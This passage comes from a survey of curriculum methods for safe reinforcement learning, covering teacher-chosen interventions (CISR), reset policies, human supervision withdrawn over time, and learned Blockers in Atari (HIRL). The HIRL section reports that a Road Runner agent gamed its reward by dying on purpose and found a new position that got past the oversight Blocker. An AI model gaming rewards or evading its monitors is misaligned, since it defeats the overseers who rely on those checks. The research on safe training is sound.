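With frozen layers, the robot's collision rate was 8 to 14 percentage points lower in each of the new rooms, a reduction of nearly half. The fine-tuned robot took more direct routes and hit more obstacles. Marzari and colleagues think later training overwrote what the fine-tuned network had learned about detours. When obstacles were close both ahead and on the right, however, the network with frozen layers broke the rule for that situation slightly more often than the others.

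Only the freezing differed between the two curricula, so the order of the rooms was not enough by itself to reduce collisions. However, freezing preserves bad behaviors as firmly as good ones. It also leaves less of the network available for each new stage, so a designer would need a larger network to apply the same scheme to a seven-task curriculum.

These figures describe the finished robots. For training, the paper reports only success rates. When the robot with frozen layers entered the difficult room halfway through its training, it immediately succeeded slightly more often than the robot that had already spent 3 million steps there. It had therefore learned as much in the easier rooms as the other robot had from direct practice, probably with fewer crashes, though the paper doesn't report collisions during training.

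### Why some tasks benefit and others don't

Curricula take less work to test on benchmarks with built-in difficulty levels, because the designers have already made the easier tasks. *HASARD* has six tasks set in the video game Doom, each with three levels. Higher levels change parameters, such as a target's speed, and add new features. In a weapon-collecting task, the first level is an open map. The second hides the weapons behind obstacles, and the third adds worthless decoys and pits of acid.

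Its curriculum experiment used two other tasks. In one, the agent had to collect health items and avoid poison. In the other, it fired rockets at distant moving targets while trying not to hit neutral bystanders. With the curriculum, the agent earned rewards of 18.82 and 15.32 after 300 million steps. In the benchmark's main experiment, the same algorithm trained directly on the hardest level for 500 million steps and earned only 13.51 and 14.51, which suggests that longer direct training would not have matched the curriculum.

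The researchers had picked these two tasks because the algorithm did much worse on the hard levels than on the easy ones, so they expected a curriculum to help. Tomilin and colleagues tried a wider range of algorithms in *CRAX*, on four simulated robots, and the results were less consistent:

| Task | What changes from level 1 to level 3 | Effect of the curriculum on the final policy |
|---|---|---|
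| Walking robot steps around hazards | Largest gap between hazards: 6, 4, then 2 metres | Better |
| Humanoid moves under a low ceiling | Height limit: 1.30, 1.15, then 1.00 metres | Better |
| Robot arm reaches for a target | Hazards: 4, 7, then 10 | Better with all algorithms but one |
| Robot drives to goals among hazards | 12 hazards it can cross; then 8, plus 8 solid ones; then 12, plus 8 solid ones | No improvement |

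The failed case departs from the design guidelines. In the three tasks that benefited, each level made an existing challenge somewhat harder. In the driving task, the second level introduced solid obstacles for the first time and also shrank the goals. Learning to cross the edge of a soft hazard would not help the robot around a solid one, and might encourage it to drive too close. Tomilin and colleagues did not test this explanation. Designers often add new features between levels without anyone checking whether skills carry over, as in the weapon-collecting task in *HASARD*.

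Another explanation is that the driving task, which at the first level was among the easiest in the benchmark, left less room for improvement. Peng and colleagues had also found that curricula saved more feedback when the target command was harder to learn. On this view, a curriculum helps when direct training gets stuck but adds little when the agent can learn the target without one.

On the first level of the walking and ceiling tasks, even an algorithm that ignored cost finished within the limit, so agents could learn to move before the safety constraint began to restrict them. This is close to the ideal of separating skill from danger. It mattered most for the walking robot, which direct training had made too cautious.

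PPOPID, which adjusts its penalty with Stooke and colleagues' controller, was the exception on the robot-arm task, although it had gained a great deal from the curriculum in *HASARD*. Designers therefore cannot assume that a sequence that works for one task will work for another, even with the same learning algorithm.

Chance may account for some of the differences. Tomilin and colleagues trained their algorithms many times from different random starting points and found that the 95% confidence interval extended about 22% either side of the average score with five runs, and about 40% with three. *HASARD* used five runs in its main experiment and Marzari and colleagues used three, so a gain of a third on the rocket task is much less certain than a near-tripling on the health-item task.

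## Protective interventions chosen by a teacher

Designers who cannot build easier versions of a task can let the agent practise the real one throughout and change only the protection from stage to stage. The robot then drives among all five wet patches from the start, but a device stops it at the edge of each patch and moves it back. As the robot improves, the device gives it less help.

### Learning to go back

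An agent can partly learn for itself where protection should begin. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a forward policy that attempts the task alongside a reset policy that returns the agent to its starting position. One aim was to save labour, since a person often has to reset a robot after each attempt. Training the reset policy also produces an estimate of how likely the agent is to return, and a low estimate can serve as a warning.

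Before the agent carries out an action from the forward policy, the program checks the action's Q-value under the reset policy, which estimates the reward the reset policy would earn after that action. If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the Q-value estimates the probability of getting back. When it falls below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and a robot is about to drive along the top of a stairwell, where its estimated chance of returning is 0.3. The program cancels the move, but allows it once the reset policy has practised nearby and the estimate has risen to 0.6.

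At first the reset policy can return only from places close to the start, so the forward policy has little room to explore. The permitted area grows as the reset policy improves, which gives the forward policy a curriculum without anyone designing one.

In one simulated experiment, the reset policy had to learn the target skill, which was inserting a peg into a hole with a robot arm. It earned the insertion reward only when the peg was in the hole. Each round began with the peg in the hole. The forward policy pulled it out until an early abort, and the reset policy put it back. As insertion improved, the aborts happened further from the hole, so the reset policy faced steadily harder starting positions. An agent that practised only insertion, always starting with the peg outside the hole, never learned the task.

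Sometimes an abort comes too late, and the reset policy fails to return the agent. After a set number of failed attempts, the program triggers a hard reset, in which a person puts the agent back. Eysenbach and colleagues measured safety by the number of hard resets. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulation of an arm pushing a puck, which it could knock out of reach, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half the hard resets. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as in ordinary training and finished with a much higher reward, probably because it spent less time stranded at the bottom.

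These results depend on the quality of the estimates, which are least reliable in unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained a group of networks, usually 20, to estimate each Q-value. With only one network, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many hard resets. In the grid world, however, agents that aborted whenever any one network gave a low estimate were too cautious to solve the task at high thresholds.

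The method judges safety only by reversibility, so a robot that skids across a wet patch and then drives home counts as safe, even if the skid wore down its wheels. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. And the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. People who already know where the dangers are could prevent these first accidents.

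### Training wheels

Turchetta and colleagues based their framework, Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning (CISR, pronounced "Caesar"), on this kind of human knowledge. Their example is a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The parent first fits training wheels, then runs behind the bicycle ready to catch the child, then lets the child ride alone with elbow and knee guards, and finally removes the guards. The child moves to the next stage once it rides well enough with the current protection.

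Any of these protections would keep the child safe as long as it stayed in place. The parent changes them because training wheels eventually hold the child back. Similarly, in CISR each protection has to make training safe by itself, and the order of the protections determines how well and how quickly the student learns. In a sequence of practice tasks, by contrast, the order itself is supposed to reduce harm.

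The teacher in CISR is a program with a fixed library of interventions that people prepare before training. Each intervention has a set of trigger states and a reset rule that determines where the student goes after entering a trigger state. The teacher only decides which intervention is in force during each stage, unlike a human overseer, who judges each situation as it comes up.

### How an intervention changes the task

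The original task is a CMDP in which some states, the set D, are unsafe and end the episode. Since an episode can contain at most one such failure, the limit on expected failures, κ, is a limit on the probability of failing. Intervention i has trigger states Dᵢ and a reset rule Tᵢ. It replaces the transition function P with

Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if s is not in Dᵢ

Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) = Tᵢ(s′ | s) if s is in Dᵢ

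The student's actions have their normal effects except in trigger states, where the reset rule moves the student to a state outside Dᵢ whatever action it takes. The student earns no reward for that step. It must also keep its expected number of failures per episode to at most κᵢ and its expected number of visits to trigger states per episode to at most τᵢ.

The student doesn't know which states trigger an intervention. It learns in an environment where some states send it back, and each new intervention changes that environment slightly. The student carries its policy and its estimates of future reward from one stage to the next. Turchetta and colleagues trained their students with PPO and an adjustable penalty for exceeding either limit, so a student that relies on being rescued receives less reward.

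### What the two propositions guarantee

Under the proposition on eventual safety, a student that stays within its training limits is also safe without the teacher if κᵢ + τᵢ ≤ κ. Suppose κ is 0.05, τᵢ is 0.03 and κᵢ is 0.02. A student within these limits enters a trigger state in at most 3% of episodes. The altered task and the original are identical until it enters one, so it would also reach those states in at most 3% of episodes without the teacher. Even if all of those episodes ended in failure, they would add at most 3 percentage points to the failures that the teacher never prevented, which are at most 2%, for a total of at most 5%.

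This condition excludes lenient teachers. If the teacher tolerates one rescue in every ten episodes, the proposition cannot guarantee a failure rate below 10%. A conference reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper objected that a student might stay out of the trigger states and still fail somewhere those states did not cover. In the published version, such failures count towards the separate allowance κᵢ.

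The proposition on learning safety concerns the training itself, and it has two conditions:

- **Every unsafe state is a trigger state.** This excludes an intervention that overlooks a hazard, such as a device that guards the wet patches but not the stairwell.
- **No single action can take the student from a state outside the trigger set into an unsafe one.** This excludes an intervention that reacts too late. If the robot travels half a metre between one decision and the next, a guarded strip 20 centimetres wide does not protect it, because it can be outside the strip at one step and on the wet patch at the next.

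If both conditions hold and no episode begins in an unsafe state, the student cannot fail during training. This is true for any reward and learning algorithm, even if the student acts at random. But the second condition must hold for every possible outcome, including very unlikely ones. If the wheels can occasionally slip by any distance, no strip is wide enough, and the intervention can only make failures rare.

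### Deciding when to switch

Turchetta and colleagues used a much simpler rule for switching interventions than the teacher could in principle follow, which would take into account everything it has observed about a student. At regular intervals, the teacher tests the student and measures its average return and how far it exceeds its limit on rescues. The teacher switches to the next intervention when the return is high enough and the excess is low enough. These tests are as safe as the training because the current intervention stays in force.

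A curriculum with K switches uses K + 1 interventions and has two thresholds for each switch, so it has (K + 1) + 2K = 3K + 1 parameters. With one switch, the four parameters are the first intervention, the second intervention, and the two thresholds for switching between them.

The teacher learns these parameters by training one student after another, using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when only a few trials are practical. After each trial, the algorithm updates a statistical model that predicts the final performance for every setting, with a margin of uncertainty. It then tries the setting with the highest value at the top of that margin, which favours settings with high predicted performance or high uncertainty. Turchetta and colleagues compare this to human societies, which improve their curricula by educating generation after generation. Toonen and Simão's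 test for moving on also has two settings, but people chose them.

### Frozen Lake

Frozen Lake is a standard test problem in which an agent has to cross a grid without falling into a lake. Turchetta and colleagues used a 10-by-10 map with many lakes. The student moves in the direction it chose 80% of the time and slips sideways the other 20%. It earns 6 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for any other move.

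The library contained three interventions. Two were soft resets, which put the student back where it had been one step earlier. One of them took effect one square from a lake and the other two squares away, and both tolerated an average of 0.1 rescues per episode. The third was a hard reset, which took effect one square from a lake, sent the student back to the start and tolerated no rescues at all. (This hard reset is automatic, unlike the ones in *Leave no Trace*.)

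The teacher could switch twice. Turchetta and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times, each time tuning a new teacher and then using its curriculum to train ten new students. They tested the finished students without protection:

| Training | Success rate after training | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned curriculum | 0.960 | 0 |
| Soft reset one square away | 0.850 | 0 |
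| Soft reset two squares away | 0.827 | 0 |
| No protection | 0.768 | 3,076 |
| Older curriculum method | 0.574 | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0.000 | 0 |

The students under the hard reset never learned to reach the goal, likely because they hardly ever saw the reward. Suppose the route includes ten risky moves, and an untrained student has a 30% chance of entering a trigger state on each. Because every mistake sends it back to the start, it gets through all ten in only about 3% of attempts (0.7¹⁰). A mistake also ends the attempt in the unprotected task, but fewer squares are fatal there, because a student can safely walk right beside a lake.

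With a soft reset, the same student loses only one step when it makes a mistake. It needs about 14 attempts to make the ten moves, so it finds the goal early. But this causes problems later, because a student that blunders towards a lake, goes back a square and tries again still reaches the goal and collects almost the full reward. The penalty for rescues discourages this, but the limit allows some of it. Without the teacher, the same blunder can end in the lake. Students under soft resets therefore stopped improving well before they were good enough to do without the resets.

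The tuned curriculum started with a soft reset and then switched to the hard one. The hard reset was useless as a first stage because it kept the student from finding the reward. After training with the soft reset, the student already knew where the goal was and how to get there, so the hard reset's harsher consequences for mistakes could help it learn to do so without being rescued.

The older method chose interventions according to each student's progress but did not learn from earlier students, so it had to try out the interventions on every new student, which slowed training. Unprotected students also learned slowly. All students trained for 110,000 steps. Longer training might have narrowed the gap in success, but it would have added to the 3,076 failures.

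### Lunar Lander

Frozen Lake has simple rules, and its interventions exactly meet the conditions for safe learning. The student is harder to protect in Lunar Lander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing on the Moon. The landing pad in the middle is always flat, but the rest of the terrain changes in every episode. The student knows its coordinates but not its height above the ground, so the pad is the only safe place to land.

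Turchetta and colleagues prepared two interventions, each using a funnel-shaped region with the pad at the bottom. If the craft touches the side of the funnel, the teacher stops it and moves it inwards. If it is above the pad but tilts too far or descends too fast, the teacher stops it and sets it upright. The funnels differ in steepness. On a map that extends 1 unit to either side of the centre, a craft at a height of 0.3 can stray up to 0.015 units beyond the edge of the pad in the narrow funnel and up to 0.6 in the wide one.

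| Training | Success after training | Failure after training | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned curriculum | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Wide funnel | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow funnel | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| No protection | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The narrow funnel guides the craft almost straight to the pad, so students learned quickly at first. But they never learned to correct a large sideways error, because the teacher always did it for them. The wide funnel is closer to the real task and harder to learn in. The tuned curriculum used the narrow funnel first and then the wide one, moving from more help to less, as on Frozen Lake.

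This time, students trained with the curriculum were no better than those trained without protection, and they failed somewhat more often after training. At these rates, a student from the curriculum would have to fly about 47,000 episodes before its extra failures outnumbered the 1,227 it had avoided in training. The difference may not be real. When Turchetta and colleagues averaged over three separately tuned teachers, students failed 9.9% of the time with the curriculum and 9.2% without protection, and they succeeded slightly more often with the curriculum.

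They also used the tuned curriculum on students it had not been tuned for. Among students with noisy position readings, those trained with the curriculum succeeded in 86.7% of tests, compared with 85.5% for unprotected students, and had about 3 training failures instead of 1,652. The teacher still had exact readings. Students with a smaller neural network succeeded about as often as their unprotected counterparts, with 2 failures instead of 1,368.

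### What the teacher costs

Both tables include training failures only from students who learned from a finished teacher, not from the students on whom the teacher practised. On Frozen Lake, Turchetta and colleagues trained 10 students with random settings and then 20 more, one for each round of optimisation. At 110,000 steps each, these students took 3.3 million steps before the first student benefited from the tuned curriculum. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, one student's training would take about three hours and the teacher's nearly four days.

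Results on Lunar Lander varied so much between students that each setting required ten students. The fourteen settings therefore required 140 students, each trained for 1.5 million steps, for a total of 210 million steps.

These students trained under protection too, so training the teacher takes a lot of time but causes relatively few failures. If the 140 students failed about as often as those trained in one funnel throughout, between 1.0 and 3.4 times each, they had between 140 and 476 failures altogether. A single unprotected student had 1,229, so the teacher would prevent more failures with its first student than occurred during its own training.

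The time spent training the teacher is justified only if many students share that teacher. Divided among three hundred Frozen Lake students, it would add 11,000 steps per student, a tenth of each student's own training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, similarly prefer CISR when a curriculum can carry over from another task. For a new task about which people know little, they recommend their own method, which adjusts the cost limit during a single training run.

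Tuning may also be unnecessary. With two funnels and one switch, only four sequences are possible, and two of them never change the intervention. After a few minutes' thought, a person would probably put the narrow funnel first. A reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues suspected that a simple heuristic would do very well in both experiments, and suggested comparing the tuned teacher with one that switched at equal intervals. The final paper still compares the tuned teacher with only one other curriculum, the older method on Frozen Lake. The experiments therefore show that a good sequence helps, but they don't show that finding one takes 30 or 140 students.

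### Rescues that people can build

CISR assumes that people can supply interventions that cover every danger and work every time, which is the hardest part of the method. Turchetta and colleagues point to systems that prevent aircraft from stalling or colliding, which come close to this standard. Reviewers were less confident, and one asked how anyone could find a set of trigger states that covers all the unsafe ones without knowing the dynamics of the task. If nobody can specify the set by hand, it has to be learned from data, and the guarantee is then only as good as the learned model.

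The same reviewer noted that many of the resets teleport the student. On Frozen Lake, a real robot could go back one square as the student does. On Lunar Lander, the teacher stops a falling spacecraft in mid-air and moves it sideways, which no device could do. The framework allows only physically possible resets, so this experiment tests the logic of the curriculum but provides little evidence about whether people could build the rescue.

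The implementation also departs from the framework in how it scores students. The teacher is tuned using a score for each finished student. The framework computes this score in a specially protected version of the task, because a student may still be unsafe after training. The experiments instead scored finished students in the original task without protection, and did not count the resulting failures as training failures. For the comparison on Lunar Lander, the test lasted 200,000 steps. A skilled student lands in 150 to 250 steps, so the test included roughly 1,000 flights, of which about 100 would fail at a failure rate of 10.5%. On real equipment, the test would do far more damage than the training. Protected scoring would avoid this damage, but it would not show how a student performs without protection.

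Reviewers also raised two smaller points. In both experiments the teacher used the student's return, although the framework doesn't require the teacher to know the reward. A new teacher's first students also get worse lessons than later ones, which one reviewer thought might raise ethical questions in a real setting. The reviewers all still supported publication, and the conference's summary of their discussion described Turchetta and colleagues' framework as novel, clear and general.

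### Building the intervention rule

Wagener, Boots and Cheng objected in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) that CISR did not specify how to construct interventions or guarantee how well the student would perform. Their method starts from a backup policy, such as braking, that is safe from the initial state. For each action the student proposes, the program estimates how much more dangerous it is than what the backup policy would do. Whenever the difference exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over, and in the student's training data the episode ends there with a penalty.

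Wagener and colleagues proved that a student that learns this altered task well is almost as safe as the backup policy once the protection is removed, provided that the estimates of danger are not too optimistic. They also proved a limit on how much the protection can reduce the student's return. If the best policy for the original task would trigger an intervention with probability p, the student loses at most 2p of the highest possible return (2% when p is 1%), apart from whatever it loses by learning imperfectly. If the best route runs through a guarded area, p is close to 1 and the result no longer limits the loss, so the student may never learn that the route exists.

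The proof requires that the student always has at least one action that the program would not override. Otherwise, even the best policy in the altered task may trigger the intervention, because the reward collected on the way outweighs the penalty. The condition holds automatically when the backup policy acts only through the student's own controls. The interventions in CISR can do things that the student cannot, like an external kill switch on a robot, and for these the designer has to check the condition separately.

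One of their experiments shows what can happen when the condition fails. A simulated running robot had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. A simple rule intervened when the predicted height after the next action was close to the limit. The rule prevented every violation during training, but the trained robots were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the rule left no permitted action in some states. Robots trained with interventions that planned several steps ahead stayed safe without them.

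### Widening the safe region

Recent work gradually changes one intervention instead of switching between a few. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot strays too far from an upright stance. The permitted distance starts small and grows linearly during training. Like a fixed timetable of practice tasks, this schedule gives the robot more freedom whether or not it is ready.

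Compared with ordinary PPO, which has no protection, the method reduced falls during training by a factor of 255 on a simple two-dimensional runner, 43 on a four-legged robot called Ant and 21 on a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog. Its final rewards were as high or higher. On Ant, Daneshmand and colleagues also tried growing the region logarithmically, growing it in steps and keeping it constant, but the linear schedule earned the highest reward.

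Ant is the most informative case because its recovery controller was poor. 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall, far short of the reliable rescue that CISR assumes. To handle this, the new method computes the policy's usual learning signal only from steps on which the robot itself was in control, so the robot gets no credit or blame for the controller's actions. It also trains the robot to imitate the controller, but only in recoveries that succeeded. With both techniques, Ant met the researchers' standard of success in all ten training runs, while none of the five comparison methods met it in any.

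Like the failure counts in CISR, these figures leave out the preparation. Daneshmand and colleagues trained each recovery controller separately beforehand, and they assume in their comparison that one already exists. They also expect the controller to remain active after training, so their students do not have to act without it.

A schedule can adapt to the student even if the teacher has not practised on other students. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), an existing policy acts as the teacher and takes over when the student's action looks too risky. The program adjusts the threshold for taking over based on how safe recent training has been, and the teacher's influence declines as the student improves.

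## Live human supervision that is gradually withdrawn

People often recognise danger when they see it, even if they could not have described it in advance. An operator may notice the robot about to drive over a loose cable that no designer thought to include among the trigger states. But live supervision requires someone's time throughout, so most systems that rely on it include some way for the person to reduce their involvement.

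Supervision counts as a curriculum only if the learner's conditions change in stages that lead to the target task. An operator who stands by with a stop button throughout a robot's training is only supervising. A curriculum could have three stages: the operator guards the whole room until the robot has docked ten times without being stopped, then guards only the stairwell, and finally leaves the robot to do the target task unsupervised. If a program learns to copy the operator and takes over the button permanently, that isn't a curriculum, because the robot still trains under the same protection.

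### Parenting

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, modelled their method loosely on the way people raise children. It has four components.

With human guidance, an agent in unfamiliar surroundings pauses and proposes two actions to its "parent", who picks one, accepts either or rejects both. The chance of asking is pᶠ, where f is the number of times the agent has already asked in similar surroundings and p is a setting between 0 and 1. The agent therefore always asks the first time. After three questions, the chance of asking again falls to 12.5% if p is 0.5, but only to 97% if p is 0.99.

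The agent records clips of its behaviour, and the parent later gives a preference between two that start from the same state. One clip begins with the action the agent currently rates highest, and the other begins with an alternative.

Direct policy learning uses both kinds of answer to train the policy to predict the parent's choices. If the policy gives one action a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, it predicts a 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% chance that the parent will prefer the first. If the parent prefers the second, training shifts probability towards it. The agent can therefore learn that a dangerous action is bad without trying it.

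An agent that only copied its parent's judgement of single actions would be short-sighted. Maturation, the fourth component, gradually lengthens the clips from one action to two once the policy has settled, and then to three. A parent who cannot see why a move is good may still recognise that it leads to a good result. In a clip of T actions, the newest policy chooses only the first, and the policies from earlier stages choose the rest. Frye and Feige explain this using the example of a parent who can see only one move ahead in chess. If the newest policy chose the final move too, it might set up a checkmate that the parent could not see, and the parent might reject a good clip.

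If the parent's answers are perfect, actions have predictable results and each policy settles before the next stage, the agent learns to maximise

V_T(s) = max [r + V_{T−1}(s′)]

where the maximum is over actions, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. V₀ is the future reward the parent would collect by following its own policy. This is value iteration, a standard calculation that converges to the best policy, so the agent can overtake its parent.

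Frye and Feige tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. They trained it 1,000 times with each method and reported these averages:

| Training | Deaths before learning the best policy | Guidance questions | Clip comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | – | – |
| Direct policy learning without guidance | 47 | – | 51 |
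| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

Learning directly from the parent's answers prevented most deaths even without live protection. The most cautious version needed about as many answers as the version without guidance, but it got them before the agent acted.

To test maturation, they used a garden where the parent's policy watered about two plants per ten-step episode. After 1,000 questions at each clip length from one to four, the agent came close to the score of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which watered more than five. By then it outperformed its parent, but it had used 4,000 questions on a very small task.

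Another test removed the supervisor after training. In 100 trials, no agent took a shortcut that the supervisor would have punished. But four agents ran into a wall because the grid looked different without the supervisor.

In all of these experiments, a program that knew the grid worlds exactly took the place of the human parent and gave all the answers. A real parent would make mistakes. Maturation is a curriculum in the strict sense because each clip length is a stage, and the agent moves to the next stage when its policy has settled. Guidance fades more crudely, based on the number of questions asked, whether or not the agent has learned from the answers.

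### Roles that work with any learner

Parenting trains the policy directly, so it only works with agents built for it. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, asked how a person can help an agent whose inner workings are unknown. Their answer is a protocol program, which sits between the agent and its environment and changes what passes between them. This allows several roles:

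| Human role | What the program changes | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking actions | The action | The robot tries to drive onto the stairs, stays where it is and loses points |
| Adjusting rewards | The reward | The operator deducts points for a near miss |
| Simplifying observations | The state the agent receives | The operator hides a confusing sensor reading |
| Judging readiness | The environment | The robot practises in a simulator until the operator approves it for the real room |

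Judging the agent's readiness creates a curriculum by itself, but the person's other roles do so only if the person changes the help as the agent improves. The drawback of generality is that the agent cannot ask informative questions and the person cannot fit the advice to what the agent already knows.

Someone who blocks actions doesn't need perfect knowledge of the task. Suppose the person's estimate of each action's long-term value is wrong by at most β, and the program blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest. Abel and colleagues proved that this never blocks the best action and that every permitted action is at most 4β worse than the best. The 4β is the 2β margin, plus β in case the person underrates the best action and β in case they overrate the permitted one. A catastrophic action is therefore certain to be blocked only if it is more than 4β worse than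 the best. The bound applies to each action separately, so an agent that repeatedly takes poor permitted actions can lose more than 4β in total.

In a task with few states, the program can store every blocked action in a table, and the person can leave after the agent has attempted each catastrophic action once. In a larger task, the same situation may never recur exactly, so the program has to generalise from its examples.

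### Training a replacement for the overseer

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with real overseers in *Trial without Error*. In their scheme, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), a person watches every step, replaces catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalizes the agent for each attempt. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate these decisions. When it does well enough on examples held back from its training, it takes over from the person.

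Two of the researchers acted as overseers for three Atari games, which they slowed down so that a person could keep up. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers made it cautious, accepting that it would block some safe actions in order to miss as few catastrophes as possible. They defined a catastrophe for each game:

- **Pong:** moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen.
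- **Space Invaders:** shooting one's own defensive barriers.
- **Road Runner:** losing a life on the first level.

An overseer can prevent all of these at the last moment, but this is not true of every accident. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides on the same project, Evans gives the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, where the overseer has to act well before the crash.

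Agents trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents trained with HIRL caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also prevented every catastrophe when used with other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

The Blocker failed on Road Runner, a game in which agents can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer. This position probably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels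 in the training data and retrained the Blocker. With the new version, the agent still died 100 times per million frames, compared with 5,000 times without oversight.

HIRL is a handover rather than a curriculum, because the person leaves when the Blocker is ready, regardless of what the agent has learned, and the Blocker stays permanently. One experiment showed why the Blocker has to stay. Agents that were no longer blocked kept causing catastrophes, despite receiving large penalties for them. Even after mastering Pong, an agent still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes. The attempts ended only when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its top-rated action. They attributed the problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons while learning new ones. A curriculum that removes protection while the agent is still learning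 faces the same risk, because an agent that passes a safety test may not remain safe.

### How the hours add up

Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. The time grows in proportion to the rarity of catastrophes:

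| Observations per catastrophe | Time to collect 120 examples |
|---|---|
| 166 | 4.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 27 hours |
| 10,000 | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 111 days |

The days in the table are 24 hours long. The last row is realistic, because ρ rose to about 100,000 once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone. The overseer therefore collects examples fastest from an incompetent agent. This conflicts with other kinds of curriculum. If easy practice tasks teach the agent to avoid danger before the overseer arrives, the Blocker will have little to learn from. Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the overseer is there to block them.

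Humans have to supervise training for longer when some dangers appear late. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it can fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising it would take a year or more of labour, while Evans's slides give three years for an Atari game of that length. At 0.8 seconds per frame, supervision would take about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work.

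Even these figures may be too low for a Blocker that has to be extremely reliable. If it caught all 120 new catastrophes in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 new catastrophes without a miss, or 111 hours of watching at the original Pong rate. The test also assumes that later catastrophes resemble earlier ones, which they did not in Road Runner.

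Reviewing recordings afterwards is less demanding than supervising live, because nobody has to keep pace with the agent, but it cannot prevent the harm it identifies. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, requested feedback only on runs that contained enough unfamiliar states, so requests became rarer as training went on. In one comparison, their method needed about 1,950 reviews, all simulated.

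### Letting the learner ask

An overseer could save far more time by responding only when the learner asks for help, but the learner may not know when it needs help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as training gets longer, even if its mentor would never cause one.

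They also found conditions under which the agent can safely become independent. Similar situations must call for similar actions, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm then asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and its added risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both approach zero as training gets longer. The rate of asking may fall slowly, however. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the length of training and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Training ten times as long multiplies the bound by 6.8 with one measurement and by 9.5 with ten, so in the second case the agent may need almost as much help per hour as before.

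*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that must also earn reward, without resets, in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a simulated car to predict when an expert would want to take over and to ask for help at those moments. The car learned by imitating the expert, without a reward. The expert could supervise each method for at most 2,000 steps. The car that asked for help drove 7,700 steps in training, with the expert involved in 1,900, and then completed 82% of test drives. The best method that required constant supervision reached the limit after 2,000 steps of driving and completed 62%. The expert was a neural network, which can respond instantly, whereas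 a person asked to take over a moving car needs time to understand what is happening.

### Fewer takeovers on real robots

Work in 2026 has cut the time people spend controlling robot arms during training. It is usually compared with HIL-SERL, a 2025 system in which an operator watches the robot and corrects it by remote control. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the operator's corrections with automatic ones based on a single recorded demonstration. A program guides the arm back when it strays more than two centimetres from the recorded path, and replays part of the recording when the arm gets stuck. All help ends permanently once the arm completes the task with fewer than ten interventions in an episode, so one lucky episode is enough to end it. On five of six tasks, the arm reached a 100% success rate at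 least as quickly as with HIL-SERL.

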